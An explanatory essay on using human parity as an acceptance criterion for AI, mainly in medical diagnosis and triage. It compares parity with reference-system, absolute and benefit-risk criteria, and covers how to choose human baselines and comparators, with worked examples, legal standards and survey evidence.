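# Human parity as an acceptance criterion for AI in medicine, aviation, content moderation and general-purpose agents

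## What a human-parity criterion says and what the alternatives are

A human-parity criterion allows a machine to take over a task only if it does the task at least as well as people do, or causes no more harm than they do. It is one kind of acceptance criterion, a condition that a system must meet before anyone may use it. Applying it requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task, and a comparator, which is the particular person, team or existing arrangement that supplies the baseline. For software that looks for cancer in X-rays, the baseline might be "finds 80% of cancers". That figure depends on whether the comparator is a junior doctor, a specialist or two specialists checking each other, so the choice of comparator can decide whether the software passes. Regulators and companies face the same kind of decision about software that flies aircraft,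 removes posts from social networks, or works through office tasks on its own with a browser and an email account.

The idea entered regulation through driving. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel the transport minister appointed, concluded that the state could not justify licensing automated cars unless they were expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to frame their principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which also require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News'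 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Four forms of criterion

A regulator can require a new system to be no worse than the existing system, instead of requiring it to match a person. The existing system may contain several people, their equipment and the procedures that catch their mistakes, or no people at all. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) allows a company that wants to change something on a railway to show that the result is at least as safe as a "reference system". The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions under similar operating and environmental conditions.

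American regulation of medical devices also uses a comparison of this kind. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can often get it onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold, a standard the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes as comparative in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The maker of a high-risk device must instead demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. Comparison with existing devices carries old faults forward unless regulators stop allowing faulty devices as the point of comparison. The FDA has had to bar 1,758 devices from this use since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

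An absolute target limits the rate of failure or harm without comparing the system to people or to its predecessors. The railway regulation contains two such limits for electronic functions. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, typically one that affects a large number of people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, or one failure in a billion hours. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million hours. Aviation also relies on absolute targets.

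Lastly, a regulator can weigh benefits against risks and approve the system if the benefits are larger. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes how its reviewers do this. They consider the size and likelihood of the benefit; the severity, rate and duration of harmful events; the uncertainty of the evidence; and the other treatments or tests available to patients. If patients have no alternative, the FDA may approve a device whose benefit is very small and considerably uncertain, provided the probable benefits still outweigh the probable risks. It also warns that such a judgement can become outdated, because the weights change when other treatments arrive.

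### Measuring a diagnostic system

The same product can pass under one of these four forms and fail under another. Explaining how requires a few measures from medical testing, which a real trial can illustrate. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics to test software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same people's eyes, and its grades were the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct. More than mild disease was found in 198 participants, or 23.8%, and this share is called the base rate. The software detected disease in 87.2% of these participants (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity).

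The trial set absolute targets of sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, and did not compare the software's performance with that of clinicians. The software exceeded both targets, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty and repeats the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

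The percentages are estimates from a sample, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off they might be. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval for specificity ran from 88.3% to 92.7%, well above the threshold. The interval for sensitivity was wider, from 81.8% to 91.2%, because far fewer participants had the disease. The data therefore don't rule out a true sensitivity of 83%, which is below the 85% threshold, and an evaluator who wanted the whole interval above 85% would have rejected the software. A criterion that sets a threshold is incomplete unless it states whether the estimate or the whole interval has to exceed it.

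The base rate affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. With the trial's sensitivity, specificity and base rate of 23.8%, about three in four positive results are correct. If the same software were used in a population where 5% have the disease, only about one in three would be, because a larger share of the people tested would be healthy and could produce false alarms.

### One system under all four criteria

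Suppose a company offers a new system for the same disease, and a clinic network examines 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The figures in this example are invented and, for simplicity, treated as exact.

| Who reads the images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained grader | 80% | 90% | 200 | 900 |
| Two graders, with a third to settle disagreements | 88% | 94% | 120 | 540 |
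| The AI system | 84% | 92% | 160 | 720 |

If the criterion is "no worse than people" and the system is compared with one grader, it passes easily because it misses fewer cases and refers fewer healthy people to a specialist.

But suppose that patients in this network currently get two graders and an arbiter. Compared with that system, the AI would miss 40 more cases and make 180 more needless referrals a year. The network could truthfully announce that the AI outperforms a trained human and still give its patients worse care than before.

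The system fails the absolute target from the retinopathy trial because, although it meets the specificity threshold, its sensitivity is one percentage point too low, which here means ten patients a year. The single grader would fail by a wider margin. A drawback of absolute targets is that they can keep out a machine while leaving in place a person who does the job less well.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on where the system is used. In a region with no graders, where most cases of this disease go undetected until people lose sight, the system would find 840 cases and make 720 needless referrals, and a reviewer would probably approve it. In the network with two graders and an arbiter, it would find 40 fewer cases but save staff time. That would be hard to defend on health grounds, though staff might spend the saved time on other patients.

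The form of the criterion can change the verdict, so it matters who chooses the form. Under the European railway regulation, the company proposing the change chooses whether to rely on codes of practice, comparison with a reference system or an explicit estimate of the risk. The independent assessor may not impose any of these methods and may only check that the company has applied its choice properly.

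### Three claims inside "as good as a human"

People who call a system as good as a human may mean that it is right as often, that it does no more harm, or that people can rely on it as they would on a person. Evidence that a system is right as often does not show that it does no more harm, and neither finding shows that people can rely on it as they would on a person.

Two graders can be equally accurate but miss different numbers of sick patients. The single grader in the example makes 1,100 errors in 10,000 cases, 200 of them missed disease and 900 of them needless referrals. A hypothetical system that missed 500 cases and referred 600 healthy people would also make 1,100 errors, so both would be 89% accurate, but the second would send 300 more people home with untreated eye disease. The FDA's guidance treats the two kinds of error separately because a false positive may expose a patient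 to the risks of unnecessary treatment, while a false negative may deprive a patient of effective treatment.

Comparing harm therefore means comparing risk, which is usually simplified to the probability of a bad outcome times its severity. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral (an invented weight, and such weights are contentious in practice), the grader's errors come to 2,900 units of harm and the rival's to 5,600. The two railway targets also account for severity, because the permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower when an accident could kill many people instead of one or a few.

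Severe harms are usually rare, so a study may well end without one, which is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the standard correction, the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. This follows because, with a true failure rate of p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

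*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applied the rule to liver damage from a painkiller in a planned sample of 1,250 patients. Even if none of them had liver damage, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If 50 of those patients were over eighty and none had liver damage, the rate in that group could still be as high as 6%. Testing alone cannot show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, because the rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

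Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three claims to test, and a score on a set of stored images is little evidence of it. A patient who trusts an eye doctor relies on the doctor's years of training, a licence that others can withdraw, the doctor's ability to notice when a photograph is too poor to read, and someone being answerable for mistakes. The score measures none of this for a machine, so each part needs its own evidence or arrangement. Institutions have gone furthest in rearranging responsibility. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. For the retinopathy software that the FDA authorised in 2018, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

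### The case for parity and the case against it

Human parity has several advantages as a criterion. People can picture it more easily than a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In public workshops described in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a report by Britain's Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. They supported it more once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver, although many found the phrase ambiguous. Parity also starts from a level of risk that society already lives with, so a regulator does not have to invent a number and defend it. The most important advantage seems to be that parity does not demand perfection, because a rule that rejects every system that sometimes fails leaves the work with people who may fail more often.

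However, people can live with a risk without having judged it acceptable. Patients put up with missed diagnoses partly because they had no better option, and human practice has seldom passed anything like the railway test of still qualifying for approval today. Some respondents to the British government similarly complained that matching a good driver is an unambitious standard for a machine with better sensors and no fatigue. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned that aggregate comparisons can mask important differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. A parity criterion can also be impossible to check directly for years. The Department for Transport declined to attach a number to its own standard because early fleets would be too small for statistically significant conclusions and some regional collision records were unreliable.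 It proposed to assess driving behaviours instead.

Evaluators who still want to use a human-parity criterion must make several decisions in order, because each depends on the one before. First, they must establish that a usable measurement of human performance exists or could be made. Next, they choose which people to compare the system with and how much better than them it should be. Only then does it make sense to design the comparison, including the non-inferiority margin (the largest shortfall they will accept), and decide whether to test the AI alone or with its human user. If the system passes on average, they still need to examine subgroups, rare cases and the kinds of error it makes. After approval, they need to maintain the baseline, since people who rely on the AI may lose the skill that the baseline recorded. In aviation, content moderation and general-purpose agents, at least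 one of these steps is seriously difficult, and where a system already exceeds human ability, matching people may be a weak requirement.

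## Checking whether a usable human baseline exists

A human baseline is usable only if it meets five conditions. The people must do the same task as the AI, on comparable cases. Someone must establish the correct answers without relying on the judgement of the people being measured. The evaluator must know how many decisions those people made as well as how many were wrong, since 50 missed cancers could be a low error rate or a high one. The evaluator must also know how much individuals differ, because some may perform far better or worse than the average. Finally, the figures must come from people working under normal conditions, with their usual tools, time pressure and mix of cases.

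Breast-cancer screening comes closer to meeting these conditions than most fields. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) sorted more than 2.9 million screen readings from Norway into true and false positives and negatives. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared readers on identical images, using 106,093 mammograms from the Netherlands, each read by two radiographers and then two radiologists.

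Performance can vary widely between individuals. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists who read mammograms of women with a sign or symptom of breast cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. It varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, so flagging more women does not fully explain why some found more cancers. Some of the spread may be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain a score of 27%. A radiologist who finds 79% of cancers on average, and sees only ten of them, will score between 60% and 100% about 96% of the time.

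Even in this field, the correct answers are incomplete. A biopsy shows whether a woman whom radiologists call back has cancer, but a cancer that everyone missed is found only later, if at all. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports estimates that radiologists miss 10% to 35% of cancers, depending partly on whether the person re-examining the old image knows that a cancer appeared afterwards.

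The table gives a rough verdict on four fields.

| Field | Same task, comparable cases | Correct answer known independently | Number of decisions known | Spread between people measured | Normal working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | Yes | Mostly, from biopsies and later cancers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the data come from the clinic |
| Airline flying | No, because crews and automation fly together | Yes for accidents, less so for errors that someone caught | Flights yes, decisions no | Partly, in simulators | Yes for flights, no for simulators |
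| Content moderation | Yes | Often not, because people dispute the correct decision | Yes, though the platform holds the figures | Possible, by giving several moderators the same post | Only if the test keeps their usual pace |
| General-purpose agents | Seldom, because few jobs consist of the tasks in a test | For some tasks, such as code that must run | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

Airlines have plenty of data on flights and accidents, but these data measure pilots working with automation, so they don't provide a baseline for humans alone. There is no comparable modern record of people flying the same routes without automation.

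### Radiologists in the laboratory and in the clinic

Clinical data on an individual reader can take years to accumulate because cancer is rare among the people screened. Evaluators therefore often run a reader study, in which clinicians judge stored cases whose answers are already known. Clinicians may perform differently in these studies than at work, and the evidence is mixed on whether they do better or worse.

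*The "laboratory" effect (2008)* compared nine experienced radiologists' recommendations on screening mammograms in a laboratory with the original recommendations from the clinic. In the clinic, the radiologists performed significantly better on average and differed less from one another. An AI that matched them in the laboratory might therefore fall short of them in the clinic.

Evans and her co-authors found the opposite for missed cancers. Over nine months they slipped 100 extra mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that the base rate rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in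 the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This experiment changed the setting and the base rate together, so it cannot separate their effects. Other research suggests that rarity matters by itself. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need more evidence before reporting one, though they may be just as good at telling a cancer from healthy tissue.

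This can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose an AI whose threshold stays fixed when cancers become rarer misses 20% of the same 50 cancers. It would do worse than the radiologists in the laboratory, who missed 12%, but better than those in the clinic, who missed 30%. Screening in North America involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a test set that is half cancers has a far higher proportion of them than normal work.

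Some evidence is more favourable to test sets. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten expert readers in Australia sets of about 200 examinations that each had previously read in the clinic. Agreement between the clinic and test readings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the women's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they could not. A separate group that read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so ordinary inconsistency accounted for much of the disagreement. The study also suggests that radiologists did better in the clinic in some earlier research because they had computer assistance or extra images there that were not available in the laboratory.

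Soh and her co-authors warn that test sets may inflate sensitivity. Their own design probably increased this inflation, because up to half the cancers in each set were ones the reader had missed the first time. A reader is likely to score better on a second reading of cases chosen that way, even if the reader has not improved.

An evaluator cannot correct for all this with a standard adjustment, because even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Clinical records are the better baseline where they exist. Where they don't, the best substitute is probably to slip cases with known answers into normal work. Evans and her co-authors did this, but they had to create fictitious patient records and set up safeguards to keep the inserted cases out of official reports.

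### Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the missing textbooks

A test can also take away the resources people normally use. One example is *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI began with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file released findings only on request, and invented plausible results for tests the published case did not mention. Another model scored the final diagnosis against the published one.

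MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. With OpenAI's o3, it reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 per case in simulated medical costs, or 85.5% at $7,184. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9% at $2,963, and the best reached 41%. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores above cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch did not favour it.

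Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability and not that of other AI tools. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and so removed much of real clinical practice. The ban is a sensible way to protect the test, but it means the baseline measures how physicians perform without their usual resources. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and call their physician figures a first-order approximation.

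The physicians had other handicaps besides the ban. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, who might normally refer such patients to specialists. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* nevertheless called the physicians "experts" when it announced the result. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the AI would diagnose disease in healthy people. The gap of 60 percentage points may well persist when physicians can consult a textbook and a colleague, but the study cannot show how much of it would remain.

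Later studies address parts of the problem. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) gave each physician five cases from their own department. The physicians diagnosed the cases first from their own knowledge, then again with either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI system called RaDaR. The internet-only group provides the baseline that the Microsoft study lacks. Comparing the two groups is more reliable than comparing each physician's first and second attempts, because physicians can improve on a second attempt just by thinking longer.

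*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared its AI agent, MIRA, with ten physicians working under the same conditions, ranging from a newly qualified doctor to specialists with over a decade of experience. Identical conditions, though fair in one sense, can be unnatural for people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only simulations handicap physicians by making them work from another clinician's written account of the patient. To test whether an AI can replace current practice, an evaluator needs physicians working as they normally do, even if that gives them resources the AI lacks.

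### Early parity claims in speech and translation

Weak baselines had already produced disputed claims of human parity outside medicine. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Their system had a word error rate of 5.8% on one set of recorded telephone conversations and 11.0% on a harder set, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The next year George Saon and colleagues at IBM measured human transcribers again with a more careful procedure and found error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. The Microsoft system fell short of parity with those figures by 0.7 percentage points on the first set and 4.2 on the harder one.

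In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity for Chinese-to-English news translation after bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference when they judged whether isolated sentences conveyed the right meaning, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that a name has been translated in two different ways. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that some of the Chinese source text had itself been translated from English, which made it easier to translate back. The re-tests overturned the claim about that system, but they don't show what current systems can do.

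### What a report on a human baseline must state

Readers can catch such flaws only if evaluators describe how they obtained the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its requirements for human baselines would suit most other fields.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
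|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How evaluators recruited them, and any bias this may have caused |
| Scores | Suitable summary figures | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those figures, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How evaluators motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

A human baseline is too low if the people tested lack time, tools or motivation. This makes an AI look more dangerous than it is in a test for dangerous abilities, and makes an acceptance test easier for it to pass.

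STREAM assesses how well evaluators report a test, so a baseline can be fully described and still be poor. Nori and colleagues disclosed their physicians' specialties, how long the physicians took and which resources they could not use. Critics could object to the baseline because they had these details.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three AI companies' reports. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and his co-authors added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, which required them to identify every correct answer, while the model had to pick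 only one. The format affects scores substantially. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early single-answer version and 44% on the harder one.

If there is no human baseline, STREAM requires evaluators to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. A baseline may be missing because measuring people is too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or because earlier models have already far surpassed them. Evaluators can then ask a panel of experts to set thresholds, or compare the system with a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparison with other models can hide a gradual rise in ability, because each new system looks unremarkable beside the last even as overall ability rises to a worrying level. An evaluator who uses either method is no longer applying a human-parity criterion and should not describe the result as human parity.

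## Choosing which human to compare with, and how much better to require

Once evaluators can measure human performance, they must decide whose performance the AI has to match. They could choose the average practitioner, a competent one, the best specialist, the person who does the work in a given place, or nobody.

Suppose a health service takes 20,000 calls a year about chest pain, and nurses decide which callers to send to hospital. Of these calls, 1,000 are true emergencies. A company offers an AI that refers 90% of the emergencies and needlessly refers 55% of the other callers. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) supplies the figures used here for the average nurse. The other figures are hypothetical.

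| Comparator | Emergencies referred, per 100 | Other callers referred needlessly, per 100 | Verdict on the AI (90 and 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nurse | 84 | 66 | Passes |
| Competent nurse, rested and following the protocol | 91 | 52 | Narrowly fails |
| Best cardiologist | 97 | 35 | Clearly fails |
| Assistant in a clinic with no nurse or specialist | 65 | 45 | Finds more emergencies but makes more needless referrals |
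| Nobody, so callers decide for themselves | 55 | 20 | The same, with larger differences |

The average is a natural choice if the AI will replace a whole workforce, because matching it leaves the total number of missed emergencies unchanged. But an AI that matched the median of the 123 radiologists described earlier would still harm the patients of the strongest readers, while helping those of the weakest.

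"Competent" is ambiguous. The competent nurse in the table, like the careful and competent driver in British law, is better than the average, which includes people who are tired or distracted. But employers also use the word for the minimum they will tolerate, which most practitioners exceed. A nurse who only just meets that minimum might refer only 75 emergencies in 100, and the AI would pass if compared with that nurse.

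Comparing the AI with the best cardiologist makes sense only where patients could otherwise see one. In the clinic with no nurse or specialist, rejecting the AI because a cardiologist would do better leaves patients with the assistant, who refers 25 fewer of every 100 emergencies than the AI does. But if the clinic's callers have the same mix of conditions as the service's, the AI also makes about eight more needless referrals than the assistant for each extra emergency it finds. Compared with callers who decide for themselves, it makes 19 more. A clinic that sends patients to hospital by helicopter might accept eight needless referrals for each extra emergency found, but not 19.

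Even when an AI system seems to replace nobody, someone would usually make the decision without it. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compared an older generation of symptom-checking apps with ordinary people. The apps classed 24.7% of cases that needed only self-care as emergencies, compared with 4.1% for the laypeople. Emergency autoland is a clearer case of replacing nobody, because it lands an aircraft when no pilot is able to.

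In real data too, the choice of comparator decides whether an AI passes. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency ratings that nurses and two AI models gave about 1,500 children with physicians' ratings. The nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. If the criterion is parity with nurses, ChatGPT 4o passes and Grok 3 fails. Neither model could have beaten the physicians, because the physicians' ratings were the reference standard.

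### What negligence law requires of a practitioner

Negligence law usually requires reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent person would have done, but this is not a ready-made definition of competence. An article in Lawfare explains that a jury ordinarily decides what such a person would have done. Legislators can settle the question in advance for well-defined situations, such as traffic offences. For doctors and lawyers, the profession sets the standard. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, considers what would follow if courts treated AI developers in the same way. The law would then enforce the AI community's customary practices, so the legal standard would be only as demanding as those practices.

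Neither version gives an error rate. A doctor who misses a heart attack has not been negligent if she examined the patient as a competent doctor would have. A court judges how someone behaved in one case, whereas an evaluator has to predict how often a system will fail over thousands.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to judge AI by the same standard as people. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the standard offers useful guidance in fields where human behaviour has set the norm, since nearly every area of American law already uses the idea of reasonable behaviour. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, replies that the standard is too low, because AI can and should outperform people on many tasks. The law's idea of a reasonable person also allows for human limits. A tired nurse may reasonably forget a rare drug interaction, but that excuse does not apply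 to software that stores every known interaction.

An alternative is to compare an AI with other AI systems, though Diamantis objects that there are often too few of them to provide a baseline. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, proposed switching from the human standard to this one in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). An organisation would be liable for an autonomous system as an employer is for its staff. Courts would at first judge the system by the standard for human staff and, once the technology outperforms people, by comparable technology that the organisation could be expected to use.

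This proposal avoids freezing the standard at the human level, but it could give hospitals a legal reason to keep using nurses who miss more emergencies than an AI would. Suppose a hospital's AI refers 90 out of 100 emergencies and a rival product refers 95. The hospital might be liable for a missed emergency because it had not bought the rival, while a hospital that kept its nurses, who refer 84, would be held only to the human standard.

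Diamantis proposes treating an AI as negligent if it causes injuries at a higher rate than the average for all the people and AI systems doing the same work. This baseline moves as AI systems take on more of the work. Suppose people cause ten injuries per 10,000 decisions and AI systems cause four on average. When people make 90% of the decisions, the combined rate is 9.4, so an AI with a rate of six passes. When AI systems make 90%, the combined rate falls to 4.6 and the same AI fails. The rule works even when few AI systems exist. But the combined rate is a fair baseline only if people and AI systems handle similar cases, and it ignores how severe the injuries are.

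These proposals concern who pays after an injury. A regulator who used one as an acceptance criterion would also have to decide what happens to approved systems when the baseline changes.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that many people want more than parity. In spring 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The questionnaire covered triage of chest pain, triage of sore throats, and detection of heart attacks from an electrocardiogram. For each task, the researchers stated how well people perform and asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer needlessly.

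For chest pain, where the nurse referred 84 of 100 emergencies, physicians required the AI to refer 95 and the public required all 100. Both groups wanted at most 50 needless referrals among 100 patients without emergencies, compared with the nurse's 66. The hypothetical AI in the table does better than the nurse on both measures but would not meet either group's requirements. About 225 physicians (a 45% response rate) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

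No trial could show that an AI meets the public's standard. By the rule of three, an AI that missed none of 1,000 emergencies might still be missing three in 1,000. Another problem, which Rasmus Arvidsson raises in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, is that an AI can avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, which makes it useless.

Respondents may simply want better triage, whether from a human or an AI. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* found that Dutch family doctors would aim to miss only 0.1% to 1.0% of diagnoses of acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and closely related emergencies. One Dutch study of 298 patients found that doctors missed 8.2%, so people evidently hold human care to targets it does not meet.

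Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed their radiology department in Copenhagen, which had begun using an AI to diagnose knee arthritis. The AI misclassified the first patient. At a morning conference, staff answered a phone poll on how often people, and then AI, could acceptably make mistakes on this task. The 44 staff in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

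That is direct evidence of a double standard, though it comes from one department soon after a visible failure. The researchers excluded an outlier who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. In an earlier test, the AI had an error rate of 13%, while human readers in a research setting had rates of 10% to 14%. The staff's limit for AI would therefore rule out a system about as accurate as people, and their limit for people would rule out some of the human readers.

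Specialists often want AI to outperform their average colleague. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reports 632 complete responses, collected in 2019 from specialists and trainees in ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology in Australia and New Zealand. For disease screening, 64.1% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist. For AI that advises specialists on a diagnosis, 80.1% wanted this, and between 19% and 31% of each professional group wanted it to outperform the best specialist. Respondents may have asked more of AI in the advisory role, even though a specialist would check its work, because they see little use in advice no better than their own judgement. Response rates ranged from 5.1% to 20.4%, so these percentages are rough.

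Interviews give some of the reasons. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) spoke to 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. The women forgave radiologists' mistakes more readily because making mistakes is human, and most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two worried that an AI's mistakes would be systematic. Even so, many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do.

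The double standard may also depend on how researchers ask about it. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026), 181 people, most of them with an eye disease that damages central vision, ranked 13 ways of handling their scans. The options varied in error rate, speed, who read the scan first and whether anyone checked that reading. The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the ranking and the presence of a check for 33.6%, but whether a human or an AI read the scan first accounted for only 10.9%. On average, respondents had almost no preference between the two. Ranking is probably a better guide to what patients would choose than asking for a maximum error rate, because it forces respondents to make trade-offs, while a maximum lets them demand perfection without giving anything up. However, this sample was self-selected,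 and another 193 people did not finish the survey.

Direct questions about delay are even less reliable. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 116 of 146 respondents agreed that they did not care how long a scan result took, provided it was as accurate as possible. Yet 84 agreed that they did not mind who read the scan and just wanted a result quickly, so at least 54 must have agreed with both statements.

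### Whether to require more than parity

Requiring a margin above parity harms patients when it delays an AI that is already better than present care. In the health service described above, nurses miss 160 emergencies a year and the AI would miss 100, so each year of delay means 60 more missed emergencies and 2,090 more needless referrals. If one missed emergency in ten ends in a death that a referral would have prevented (an invented rate), six more people die for each year of delay.

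Anyone who defends a margin has to show that its benefits outweigh this drawback. Accountability is a weak justification. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought that the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI and 9% disagreed, but opinion was split on whether AI would make more errors than doctors. People can want someone to answer for mistakes without believing that AI makes more of them. Raising the required sensitivity from 84% to 95% does not make anyone answerable for the 5% of positive cases still missed, whereas liability rules can.

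A more serious concern is that callers do not choose to have an AI assess them. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, for technologies that operate in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. But callers did not choose the nurse's error rate either. Their stronger complaint is that the switch harms some people who would have been safe before. If the AI's misses and the nurses' misses are independent, the AI finds 144 emergencies a year that the nurses would have missed and misses 84 that they would have found. An AI that refers 95% of emergencies would still miss 42 that the nurses would have found. Requiring the AI to outperform nurses by a margin makes this group smaller, but letting callers ask for a nurse addresses the complaint more directly.

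The best argument for a margin is that the AI may be worse than its trial suggested. Its errors would also be correlated, since a flaw in the AI affects every caller, whereas a poor nurse affects only her own. If the AI referred only 80% of emergencies in practice, it would miss 200 a year, and adopting it would cause 40 extra misses instead of preventing 60. If those are the two possibilities, adoption reduces expected misses over a year only when the chance that the trial result holds is above 40%.

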